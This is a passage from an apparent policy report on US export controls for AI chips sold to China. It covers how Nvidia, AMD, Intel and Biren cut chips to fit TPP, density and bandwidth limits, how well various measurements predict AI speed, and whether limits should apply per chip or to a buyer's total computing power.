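| Nvidia RTX 4090D | December 2023 | 4,708 | 7.7 | 1,008 | 64 | TPP: 4,800 |
| Nvidia H20 | Early 2024 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 1,028 | TPP: 2,400 |
| Nvidia L20 | Early 2024 | 1,912 | 3.1 | 864 | 64 | Density: 3.2 |
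| Nvidia L2 | Early 2024 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 300 | 64 | TPP: 1,600 |
| AMD MI308 | 2024 | – | – | 5,300 (reported) | – | TPP and density |
| Nvidia RTX 5090D | January 2025 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 1,792 | 128 | TPP: 4,800 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 | August 2025 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 1,344 | 128 | Memory: 1,400 (reported) |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D | Mid-2025 | – | – | 1,398 (reported) | 128 | Memory: 1,400 (reported) |
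| Nvidia B30A | Proposed only | About 30,000 | – | 4,000 | – | None met |

### 2022 and 2023: slower links

Nvidia had the A800 in production about a month after BIS published the October 2022 rule. The letter Nvidia received in August had given it a head start by describing the same two-part test, with thresholds at roughly the A100's level. To make the A800, Nvidia reduced the A100's NVLink bandwidth from 600 gigabytes per second to 400 and left its arithmetic performance and memory unchanged.

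The H800 followed in March 2023, five and a half months after the rule. Besides slowing NVLink, Nvidia cut the chip's 64-bit speed from 67 trillion operations per second to about 1 trillion. Zhao and colleagues, the DeepSeek engineers, attribute both changes to regulation. Nvidia had no reason to cut 64-bit speed under 3A090, but it did under other US rules. BIS's definition of a supercomputer, for instance, starts at 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which takes about 1,500 H100s but 100,000 H800s. A buyer would reach the definition's separate 32-bit threshold with far fewer H800s, so the cut gave buyers less freedom than the 64-bit figure suggests. It affected AI developers almost not at all, since they hardly use 64-bit arithmetic.

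In July 2023, Intel launched a Chinese version of its Gaudi 2 chip with 21 Ethernet ports instead of the standard 24. Each port carries 25 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Adding 64 gigabytes per second for PCIe brings the chip's total to 589. One more port would have raised it to 614, over the limit.

Biren's BR100 was a Chinese chip for Chinese customers, but it fell under US rules because the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made it with American technology. When Biren announced the chip in August 2022, it had eight links of 64 gigabytes per second, or 640 in total with PCIe. Within weeks of the October rule, Biren's website listed 576, a difference of exactly one link. TSMC still reportedly suspended production while it checked whether the BR100 was legal. A year later, BIS put Biren on its Entity List, which requires a licence to supply the companies it names.

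These cuts were small compared with what buyers kept. The A800 lost a third of its NVLink bandwidth, Gaudi 2 lost an eighth of its ports, and the BR100 lost an eighth of its links. Only the H800 lost more than half its NVLink bandwidth, and DeepSeek still trained V3 on it. IFP calculates the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before BIS blocked it.

### Late 2023: less arithmetic

BIS published its TPP and density limits on October 17, 2023. By early November, the press had reported that Nvidia was preparing three data-centre chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The chips use dies of three different sizes, and each stays within the limits in a different way.

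The H20 uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

A data-centre chip with a TPP below 2,400 and a density below 3.2 needs no licence under 3A090. The H20 is 1.3% below the first limit and 9% below the second. Nvidia could hardly have raised the TPP of this die without needing a licence, because a chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more needs a density below 1.6 to avoid both controls, and that would take at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon.

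For the H20, Nvidia aimed the cuts at the arithmetic that counts towards TPP. The tensor cores lost 85% of their speed, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic outside them slowed by only about a third, from 67 trillion operations per second to 44 trillion. Because BIS had dropped its limit on links, Nvidia restored NVLink to its full 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 has much faster links than the H800 it replaced, as well as more memory.

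Density was the tighter limit for the L20. Its die covers 609 square millimetres, so a density of 3.2 allows a TPP of 1,948. Nvidia set the chip's TPP at 1,912, about a third less than that of the L40, which uses the same die. The L20 kept the L40's 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The L2 has a die of only 294 square millimetres, so Nvidia would have had to cut its TPP to about 940 to get its density below 3.2. Nvidia instead set the TPP at 1,544, just below the 1,600 at which the density limits begin. That is 20% less than the 1,936 of the standard version, the L4. The 2023 limits thus reduced the performance of Nvidia's best chip far more than that of its small ones, as BIS intended.

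In early 2024, US officials reportedly told AMD that its first chip for China was still too powerful to sell without a licence. AMD later sold the MI308, a cut-down MI300X that reportedly kept the original's 192 gigabytes of memory and its bandwidth of 5,300 gigabytes per second, a third more than that of Nvidia's H20.

The density rule gave AMD some room that Nvidia lacked. The MI300X combines eight small processor dies with four large ones that hold caches and connections. All twelve have non-planar transistors, so they all count toward the die area, which totals roughly 2,400 square millimetres. A version with all twelve dies could have had a TPP of about 3,800 and still stayed below a density of 1.6. AMD has said little about the MI308's speed, so it is unclear how much of that room the company used.

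Intel planned two Chinese versions of its next chip, Gaudi 3, for 2024. The company's technical description lists both with the same 128 gigabytes of memory and 3,700 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth as the standard chip. The server version had a power limit of 450 watts, half the original's, which suggests how much Intel expected to reduce the chip's arithmetic performance. Like Nvidia and AMD, Intel left the memory intact, a pattern that IFP and others objected to.

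### Gaming cards

The 2023 rule also covered the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card at the time. Ten weeks later, the company announced the RTX 4090D for China, with 14,592 general-purpose cores instead of 16,384. This 11% cut lowered the TPP from about 5,280 to about 4,710. The card's density of 7.7 would put a data-centre chip under the full control, but density doesn't matter for a gaming card with a TPP below 4,800.

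For the next generation, Nvidia designed the Chinese version from the start, announcing the RTX 5090D alongside the standard RTX 5090 in January 2025. It also targeted the cut better, keeping all 21,760 general-purpose cores and reducing only tensor-core speed. This lowers the TPP by 29%, from about 6,700 to 4,750, but most games run about as fast on the 5090D as on the original.

This result is close to ideal for a regulator. Gamers get nearly everything they want from the card, while someone who buys it in bulk to train models gets noticeably less. The approach worked because TPP depends on the tensor cores, which games use only for a few effects. However, the card kept its memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second, and the next limit applied to bandwidth.

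### 2025: slower memory

After the letters of April 2025 stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia turned to newer chips with ordinary graphics memory rather than trying to sell the H20 with slower memory. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that the company couldn't modify Hopper, the design generation of the H100 and H20, any further.

The RTX 5090D V2 appeared in August 2025, four months after the letters. Nvidia removed a quarter of the 5090D's memory and a quarter of the connections to it, leaving 24 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second. The cores and the TPP stayed the same. For servers and workstations, Nvidia prepared the RTX Pro 6000D, with a reported bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second.

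Judging by these two figures, Nvidia's letter very probably set the same limits as Intel's. Both 1,344 and 1,398 are below Intel's reported memory bandwidth limit of 1,400, and Nvidia would have had no reason to stop there if its own limit had been anywhere near the H20's 4,000. Adding PCIe bandwidth gives 1,472 and 1,526, which are also below the combined limit of 1,700 in Intel's email.

### The B30A

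By mid-2025 Nvidia was also planning a much stronger chip for China, the B30A. It would reportedly have had one processor die and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, half as many of each as the B300. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) put the B30A at more than 12 times the H20's processing power and more than 18 times the level at which US controls begin. Both ratios are consistent with a TPP of about 30,000, half that of the fastest B300, since the H20's TPP is 2,368 and the limit in 3A090 is 1,600.

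The B30A, half of a B300, was still far above the export limits, so it was not an export-compliant variant in the usual sense, and Nvidia needed the government to change its policy. President Trump seemed open to this in August 2025, when he spoke of a possible deal for a chip from Blackwell, the B300's generation, cut down by 30% to 50%. IFP objected that buyers could connect twice as many of the reduced chips. In December Trump approved the older H200 instead.

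A B30A with a TPP of 30,000 would also fail the January 2026 test, which requires a TPP below 21,000. But if Nvidia slowed the B30A's 4-bit mode to twice the 8-bit speed, the TPP would fall to about 20,000. The chip would then pass, since its memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second is below the test's limit of 6,500, and it would still train just as fast in 8-bit or 16-bit.

### Why the 2026 policy favours standard chips

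BIS seems to have foreseen that kind of redesign. A B30A with a slower 4-bit mode would not qualify, however low its performance figures, because the January 2026 policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States, which excludes any chip made only for China.

The new policy also gives Nvidia less reason to design cut-down chips for China. Before 2026, those were the only chips it could sell there, and each one took engineering work and a separate stock that nobody else wanted. Now Nvidia can apply to sell the H200, which it already makes for everyone. A cut-down H200 would be worth less to the buyer and would not qualify under the policy.

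Chipmakers still have reason to make China-only versions that fall below the limits, because exporting them requires no licence. A licensed H200 has to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government collects a 25% tariff when it arrives. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that it had been unable to pass any of these costs on to its customers. It was still shipping uncontrolled gaming and workstation chips to China, including cards like the RTX 5090D V2, which need neither a licence nor an inspection.

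### What the versions earned and cost

The altered chips supported a large business in China for a while. Nvidia's revenue from China rose from $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022, before that year's controls, to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, according to its annual reports. China's share of the company's revenue halved over the same period, from 26% to 13%, because sales elsewhere grew faster.

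Each rule change interrupted Nvidia's sales in China. The country had provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before October 2023, but its share fell to around 5% in the quarter that ended in January 2024, before the H20 was available in volume. The H20 then brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, about a tenth of the company's revenue, according to Nvidia. The letter arrived less than three weeks before that quarter ended. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s, on top of its $4.5 billion write-off.

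AMD took a charge of about $800 million on the MI308 in the following quarter. It later got some licences and reported about $390 million in MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025.

These losses come from building a product close to a limit. A China-only chip loses most of its value if BIS moves the limit, because customers elsewhere can buy the better original. Nvidia warns investors that a new product may fall under new controls by the time it is ready for sale, and cites the H20 as an example.

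The US government began granting licences for the H20 in August 2025, but by then China was the obstacle to sales. After members of the US Congress proposed mandatory tracking features for chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. IFP reports that Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D in the following weeks. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from its H20 licences.

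In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products, and had thereby broken the conditions on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia says US law required it to degrade the products.

According to Nvidia, a Chinese agency has also endorsed standards for new data centres that look at a chip's computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. Almost any minimum for either ratio would count against the H20, because the US limits had led to a chip with little computing performance and a lot of memory. The H20 performs 0.37 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each watt of rated power, compared with 1.41 trillion for the H100. It also performs an eighth as many operations as the H100 for each byte it can read from memory.

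In a filing quoted by Fortune (2025), Nvidia warned that it might be unable to create a competitive product for China that the US government would approve. A year later it described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and said that this had helped its competitors build up their own customers and software developers. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of that market had fallen from 95% to zero. The figure is his own and he was lobbying against the controls, but the sales figures also suggest a decline.

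### H200 sales to China in 2026

The first H200 licences came in February 2026. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May the government had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com.

Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries of H200 chips to China in mid-July as negligible. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, was deciding on each purchase separately. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on surplus H200s in the first half of its financial year. In the quarter to July, the Hopper chips it shipped to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue.

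China's position softened a little in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. Their licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those kept off the mainland and steered the buyers towards Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

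Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $108 billion in total revenue that Nvidia had forecast for the quarter. On November 17, interim chief executive Colette Kress said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

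Some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would come to $4,000 per chip, about a third of the H20's price in the orders that IFP described. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of these chips as sold, or the estimate is too high.

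Morrison Foerster notes that US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. If the chips are in a Hong Kong warehouse and were exported lawfully, they have already cleared US controls, so those controls are not holding them back. The January test determined which chip Nvidia could offer, but the Chinese government controlled the number that Chinese companies could use.

### Compliance or evasion

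Nobody has shown that any of these versions broke the chip limits. The law allows a company to sell a chip rated 2,368 when the limit is 2,400, and BIS chose numerical limits partly so that companies could work out in advance what they may sell. Nvidia disputes the allegation that it follows the letter of the rules but not their "spirit".

Critics answer that the rules were meant to hold back Chinese AI, and that Nvidia's engineers tried to preserve as much AI performance as each rule allowed. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, took this view in December 2023, warning that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that China could do AI with it, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The H20, which was about to go on sale, could still be exported without a licence for another 16 months.

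The criticism fits some chips much better than others. The A800 and H800 defeated the purpose of the 2022 rule, since BIS itself concluded that they were nearly as good for training as the restricted chips. The L20, L2 and RTX 5090D lost a good part of the arithmetic performance that BIS wanted to restrict, and hardly anyone has criticized them. The H20 lost 85% of it. If that chip undermined the controls, it did so through memory bandwidth, which BIS had not limited, and Nvidia can fairly say that it made the cuts BIS required.

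It is also unclear how a chipmaker should follow an unwritten limit. Nvidia could have left a wider margin, but a chip 20% below the TPP limit with the same memory would have generated answers for a single user just as fast. Keeping the H100's memory unchanged would have made more difference, but no rule gave Nvidia a reason to do that. IFP's main proposed remedies were a new limit and a government order to stop the sales, which implies that the fault lay mostly in the rule.

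### Huawei's designs

Huawei doesn't need to keep its chips within the TPP or density limits to sell them in China. It has been on the Entity List since 2019, so foreign foundries need a licence to make even its weak AI chips. Some analysts still see the effect of US rules throughout its products, and their case is strong if they mean the rules on factories and memory.

Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly five times the H20's TPP. Once BIS had blocked the H800, the chips with the most raw computing power that a Chinese company could lawfully buy were Chinese, and the H20's main advantages were its memory and Nvidia's software. But Huawei could not make enough of its chips. All the Huawei AI chips known to have been taken apart contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to IFP, and Huawei had stockpiled both before the US tightened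 its restrictions.

Because its manufacturing is weaker, Huawei has focused on connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable systems join 72 chips. IFP estimates that CloudMatrix's computing performance per watt is 2.5 times lower than that of Nvidia's best Blackwell servers. A buyer can make up for weak chips by using more of them, but this raises the electricity cost, which BIS's density limits rely on. That cost is a smaller obstacle in China than it would be elsewhere, because China has several times the generating capacity of the United States.

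The shortage of high-bandwidth memory has probably affected Huawei's designs as well. In September 2025 Huawei announced two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 950, with different memory of its own design. The version for prefill has cheaper memory running at 1,600 gigabytes per second, and the one for decode has memory running at 4,000. This split saves the best memory for the work that needs it. Cost alone could justify that, and companies with no supply problem have considered similar designs, so the 950 is weaker evidence of adaptation than the CloudMatrix. Neither product shows Huawei designing to meet a numerical limit in 3A090, as Biren did when it gave up one link.

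## Which measurements best predict how fast a chip runs AI models?

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, yet it generates a single answer faster. Nvidia had altered the H20 to pass a test, but TPP is also an unreliable predictor of speed for unaltered chips. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, compares Nvidia's V100 and A100 on six programs from MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests for AI hardware. The A100 has 2.5 times the V100's TPP but ran the programs only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast.

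To explain such gaps, the article sorts a program's operations into three kinds. Arithmetic limits some of them and memory traffic limits others. The rest keep neither the arithmetic units nor the memory busy, and lose their time to delays, such as waiting for an earlier result. The speedup from a new chip is then:

speedup = 1 ÷ (a/A + m/M + w/W)

Here a, m and w are the shares of the old chip's running time spent on arithmetic, memory traffic and waiting, and A, M and W are how many times faster the new chip does each. If a program spends 64% of its time on arithmetic and 36% on memory traffic, a new chip with the same memory and 14.5 times the arithmetic speed would run it only about 2.5 times as fast.

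With only its arithmetic and memory terms, the formula predicted the A100's speedup over the V100 to within 20% on five of the six programs. For the sixth, a recommendation model, it predicted a speedup of 1.8, but the real speedup was 1.2. The formula left out waiting time, which made up 65% of that model's running time on the V100.

### Simulating chips that obey the rules

A regulator also has to consider chips that nobody has built yet. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) is the first study of how the US limits affect chip design. It explores a large range of possible designs that comply with the limits on TPP, link bandwidth and performance density, and estimates how fast each would run a language model.

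A year earlier, the same Princeton group had published a simulator for this kind of work, *LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024). The user enters a chip's number of cores, the size of its arithmetic units and caches, and its memory and link bandwidth. The program cuts each large multiplication into tiles that fit in the caches, tries many ways of scheduling them, and keeps the fastest. It can simulate GPT-3 on four A100s in about 16 minutes, including 26,400 rounds of this search. It also estimates the die area, which a designer needs to calculate performance density. Its estimates of inference time were off by 4.1% on average when compared with real chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google.

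Ning and Wentzlaff found that the best compliant designs beat a restricted baseline chip by 4% in prefill and by 27% in decode. Prefill depends mostly on arithmetic, which the rules limit, and the small gain suggests that the baseline was close to the TPP limit, as the A100 is. Designers can still speed up decode by adding faster memory, because none of the three limits applies to memory bandwidth. If the 2025 estimates are about as accurate as the earlier simulator's, the 4% gain is too small to mean much, but the 27% gain is well outside the error.

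Performance density was a poor guide to how well Nvidia's H20 would run large language models. The H20's performance density is close to the V100's, but its memory is more than four times as fast, and it ran large models well enough for Chinese companies to order more than a million. *Wafer Wars*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, had predicted that the density rule would send Nvidia back to the level of the V100 and that no compliant hardware could run large language models efficiently.

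Ning and Wentzlaff also examined how well legal ratings such as TPP predict speed. Designs with the same TPP can differ in memory speed and cache size, so their simulated speeds vary widely. Adding a condition on the chip's architecture excludes some designs and narrows the range. The best combination of TPP and an architectural condition made the range up to 42.4 times narrower than TPP alone did.

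A narrow spread is useful to a regulator because one limit can stop the fast designs without restricting many slow ones. But the figure is a best case, and different conditions probably matter in each phase. In the LLMCompass simulations, prefill gained a lot from more arithmetic and larger caches, while decode gained little from either and depended mainly on memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth should therefore be the main predictor of decode speed. In the example of the 70-billion-parameter model, any chip with the H100's memory bandwidth can write at most 48 tokens per second for one user, whether its TPP is 5,000 or 50,000.

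Ning's thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), calls the current rules counterintuitive for chip architects. Engineers normally try to get the most performance from the smallest die, since a bigger die costs more to make, but the density limit rewards them for using a bigger one.

### Identifying gaming chips by their design

Ning and Wentzlaff argue that a rule could separate gaming cards from data-centre chips by features of the hardware instead of the maker's marketing. Policymakers would describe an architecture that suits games but is inherently bad at AI, and exempt the chips that match it.

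A rule could exempt chips whose tensor cores are slow compared with their general-purpose cores, or that have limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's RTX 5090D, with its slowed tensor cores, is a rough example of such a chip. A laboratory can check both properties, and a company could no longer change a chip's legal status by rewriting its advertising. The exemption only works while games make little use of tensor cores. If game developers start to rely on them, harmless cards will need the same hardware as AI chips.

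### Separate chips for prefill and decode

The group's next study, *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025), makes it harder to defend any rule with a single limit per chip. It presents designs for two chips, one for prefill and one for decode, starting from the H100. The table compares them, with TPP and performance density calculated from the designs' 16-bit speeds and estimated die areas.

| | Prefill chip | Decode chip | H100 |
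|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 30,700 | 8,600 | 15,824 |
| Performance density | 39 | 17 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 2,048 | 3,352 | 3,352 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 64, graphics | 80, HBM | 80, HBM |
| Rated power (watts) | 596 | 507 | 700 |
| Cost of die and memory (H100 = 1) | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Prefill speed (H100 = 1) | 1.08 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Decode speed (H100 = 1) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |

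The prefill chip has almost twice the H100's TPP but is only 8% faster at prefill. Besides large matrix multiplications, prefill includes smaller steps that depend on memory speed, and the chip's cheaper graphics memory slows those down. The chip costs 52% less, mainly because the study prices graphics memory at $3 per gigabyte and HBM at $9. Other estimates put HBM at $10 to $35 per gigabyte, so the real saving could be larger. The comparison leaves out packaging and design costs.

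For the decode chip, the designers kept the H100's memory but removed almost half of its arithmetic capacity and much of its cache. The resulting chip reaches 97% of the H100's decode speed with 28% less power and a die about a third smaller.

The prefill chip has 3.6 times the TPP of the decode chip, but in the simulations it is only 57% faster at prefill and is 18% slower at decode. A rule that limited only TPP, to 10,000, would not cover the decode chip, which nearly matches the H100 at decode. A rule that limited only memory bandwidth, to 2,500 gigabytes per second, would not cover the prefill chip, which beats the H100 at prefill. Under either rule, a buyer could use the chip that was allowed and rely on older hardware for the other phase.

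The two limits together would catch both chips, which supports BIS's choice to require chips to pass on both quantities in its January 2026 test. In the simulations, cutting only one quantity had a limited effect. Reducing an H100's memory bandwidth by 40% made prefill 17% slower, and halving its number of cores made decode 22% slower.

Even two limits would not stop specialised chips from making permitted computing cheaper. Zhang and colleagues simulated a service that completes computer code, where prompts are long and answers short. The service needed 25 machines with either H100s or specialised chips, but the specialised hardware, 18 machines with prefill chips and seven with decode chips, cost 41% less. For a chatbot, the saving was 19%. The coding cluster could also run the chatbot. It handled 55 requests per second, and its hardware still cost 23% less than the H100s needed for the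 same load.

All these results come from simulations, and the chip comparisons use BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, in 16-bit arithmetic. The prefill chip falls behind the H100 on prompts longer than about 12,000 tokens, which AI agents often produce. The decode chip falls behind when it serves 256 or more requests at once. A newer model with a compressed key-value cache, like DeepSeek's, might suit the decode chip less well.

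This study did not simulate training, and neither did Ning and Wentzlaff's. A chip that is fast at inference is not necessarily good at training. Scher and Thiergart note that companies don't usually design inference chips to be bad at training, though some of these chips probably lack operations that training needs. TPP is probably a better guide to training than to decode, because training uses each parameter for many tokens at a time.

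### Benchmark scores

A regulator could run a language model on a chip and time it instead of predicting the chip's speed. This benchmark would cover designs that the existing measures miss, such as Groq's. Another example is *Sangam* (2025), a design that puts arithmetic units right beside the memory to use its very high internal bandwidth. Its designers report 6 to 10 times the H100's decode throughput. The design may not perform that well in practice, since *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on decode speed, found an earlier design of this type uncompetitive for serving many users. BIS counts traffic between a chip and its DRAM, and it is unclear how much of the traffic inside such a memory module would count. A benchmark would measure the design's speed without requiring a new legal definition. It would also avoid the question of how to rate a CPU in operations per second, on which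 CSET's *A Growing Yard* asks BIS for guidance.

The independent laboratories that inspect chips bound for China could run the test. But while chipmakers normally tune their software to get a high score, an export limit would give them a reason to seek a low one. A company could submit a chip with slow software and release a faster version after the sale. Software limits can also be fragile. In 2021 Nvidia programmed its RTX 3060 gaming card to slow down when it detected cryptocurrency mining, then accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction. To get a reliable score, the laboratories would have to write fast software themselves, which can take months for an unfamiliar chip.

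BIS would also have to choose the model, the prompt length and the number of users, and these choices can change which chip ranks higher. The H20 is faster than the H100 when serving one user but much slower when serving a hundred. A designer who knows the test can build a chip that scores poorly on it but performs well on other work, so the test should measure both prefill and decode at several batch sizes and use the chip's best result in each phase.

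A foundry cannot measure a chip's speed before making it, so BIS could adopt a public simulator as its official calculator and have designers submit a description of the hardware. LLMCompass is already freely available, and because it searches for the fastest schedule, bad software would not lower a chip's rating. But it describes every chip as a set of cores with caches and a separate main memory, which doesn't fit Groq's chips or *Sangam* very well. As with TPP, a designer could also enter false numbers, which the foundry would have trouble checking.

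### Memory capacity

Memory capacity affects speed because it limits how many users a chip can serve at once. With the same 70-billion-parameter model and 4,096-token conversations, the parameters leave 10 gigabytes free on an H100, enough for the key-value caches of 14 users, and 71 gigabytes free on an H200, enough for 105. By the roofline method, the H100 can then generate about 590 tokens per second across all users and the H200 about 3,600, six times as many. Yet the two chips contain the same logic die, according to IFP, and the H200's memory is only 43% faster.

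More memory capacity can make up for slower memory. Zhang and colleagues simulated a chip with ordinary DRAM in place of HBM. The DRAM was slower but had room for much larger batches, and total throughput rose by 42%. But such a chip would be slower for a single user.

A laboratory can easily test capacity by filling the memory and reading it back, though it should count the stacks in case the maker has hidden some behind a firmware lock. It is harder to account for buyers pooling the memory of several chips. On servers with eight chips, the parameters take up a much smaller share of the memory, and the H200's advantage in the example shrinks from six times to about 1.5 times. Capacity is also a bad measure by itself, because ordinary servers can have terabytes of slow memory that are of little use for AI.

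### Power and energy efficiency

A chip's power draw is a poor predictor of its speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rated power of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 15 years. At the pace they measured, 16-bit speed would double ten times over the same period. Any power limit low enough to exclude a new chip would probably exclude many old ones too.

A laboratory could measure a chip's power draw with a meter while the chip runs a demanding program. But a maker could meet a power limit by capping that draw, with little loss of performance for the buyer. Zhang and colleagues modelled, as a comparison for their own designs, an H100 limited to 450 watts instead of 700. They assumed it would keep 76% of its peak 16-bit speed and all of its memory bandwidth, so the cap would slow decode only slightly.

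Energy efficiency, or operations per second for each watt, is more informative, and BIS already tries to capture it indirectly with its density limit. But an export rule would have to cap efficiency, and a maker could get under the cap by raising the chip's clock speed, which makes the chip faster but less efficient. If the rule relied on the data sheet, the maker could declare a higher rated power, so the laboratory would have to measure the energy used on a standard program, with all the difficulties of a benchmark. The rule would also need a minimum TPP to exclude phone processors, which can be very efficient.

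By contrast, the Chinese data-centre standards that Nvidia described to investors favour chips with more computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. Officials could check both ratios from a data sheet when a company applies to build a data centre. They would have to specify the bit length, though, because the fastest B300 performs three times as many operations per watt at 4 bits as at 8.

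Nvidia could hardly have redesigned the H20 to score well on either ratio while keeping it below the US limits. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it would have to run on about 105 watts to match the H100's operations per watt. Its memory alone would use more than that if each stack draws 30 watts, as Zhang and colleagues assume. To match the H100's ratio of computing to memory bandwidth, Nvidia would have to cut the H20's bandwidth from 4,000 gigabytes per second to about 500. A single user would then get at most seven tokens per second from the 70-billion-parameter model, instead of 57.

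## Should a rule limit each chip or the total computing power of a buyer?

Developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. If a chip half as powerful costs half as much, they can buy twice as many and get about the same total computing power for the same money. A regulator might then care less about each chip's performance than about price-performance, the amount of computing a buyer gets for each dollar.

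IFP argued against selling the B30A to China because buyers could make up for the chip's lower performance by using more chips. The B30A would have had half the B300's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, reportedly for less than half the price. IFP estimated that a B30A cluster would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same total peak speed and memory bandwidth, and thought state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

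| Cost | Share of a B300 cluster's cost | B30A cost (B300 = 1) | Share × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Networking between servers | 19% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.24 |

The server figure starts from reported prices of about $53,000 for a B300 and $22,500 for a B30A. A server also needs other parts, which cost about the same whether its chips are strong or weak. IFP found that an eight-chip H200 server cost about 10 times as much as one H200, while an H20 server cost about 13 times as much as one H20. At those multiples, a B300 server would cost $530,000 and a B30A server $293,000, so two B30A servers would cost 1.1 times as much as one B300 server. IFP assumed that networking costs rise in proportion to the number of chips and that a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server, the same ratio as between H200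 and H20 servers.

The power assumption probably understates the B30A's power use. The H20 needs little power because Nvidia switched off most of its arithmetic capacity, but a B30A would run a whole die at full speed, so two of them should draw about as much as one B300. But energy is only a tenth of the cost. If the B30A cluster used 10% more energy than the B300 cluster instead of 20% less, the total cost would rise only from 1.24 to 1.27.

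The chip's price matters more. At exactly half the B300's price, the B30A cluster would cost 38% more. Networking could lower the estimate, because a chip with half the speed may need only half the network bandwidth. If networking cost no more than in a B300 cluster, the total would be 5% higher. None of these extra costs would stop a rich company, let alone a government.

But a limit on each chip can raise the buyer's costs much more than this. An H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20, and IFP's sources price an H200 server at $400,000 to $500,000 and an H20 server at about $150,000. By the same method, an H20 cluster costs about three times as much as an H200 cluster with the same arithmetic speed. The increase is larger because most of the H20's large die goes to waste, whereas the B30A would have used its whole die. A chip limit therefore works better when it is low enough to make the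 manufacturer waste silicon. It also has to cover the right quantity, since an H20 cluster with the same memory bandwidth as an H200 cluster would cost only a little over half as much.

Price-performance also leaves out supply. IFP estimated that US companies would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies in 2026 if no American chips reached China. That ratio would fall to 3.3 if China bought 26% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, or to 4.0 if Nvidia could make more chips to compensate. The Chinese government's import restrictions also affect how many chips reach China. IFP expected these restrictions to be short-lived or to shrink, but a year later hundreds of thousands of H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

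A regulator could hardly limit computing power per dollar, because the seller sets the price and could comply by raising it. The practical alternative is to limit a buyer's total computing power.

### Totals for a site, a country or a product

A rule that limits total computing power has to define which chips to count together. BIS's 2022 definition of a supercomputer groups chips by physical space, adding up the computing power within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of three or four houses.

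President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its threshold by computing cluster rather than by chip or buyer. Companies had to tell the government about any cluster in a single data centre that had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision but only about 50,000 at 8-bit, and the order did not state a bit length. An owner could have avoided reporting by dividing the chips between two data centres, though a reporting duty gives companies less reason to do that than a ban would. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

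The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have limited the total computing power exported to most countries. A country that was neither a close ally nor under an arms embargo would have had an allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s, would not have counted towards the allowance. Thirty buyers each ordering that maximum could therefore have doubled a country's supply.

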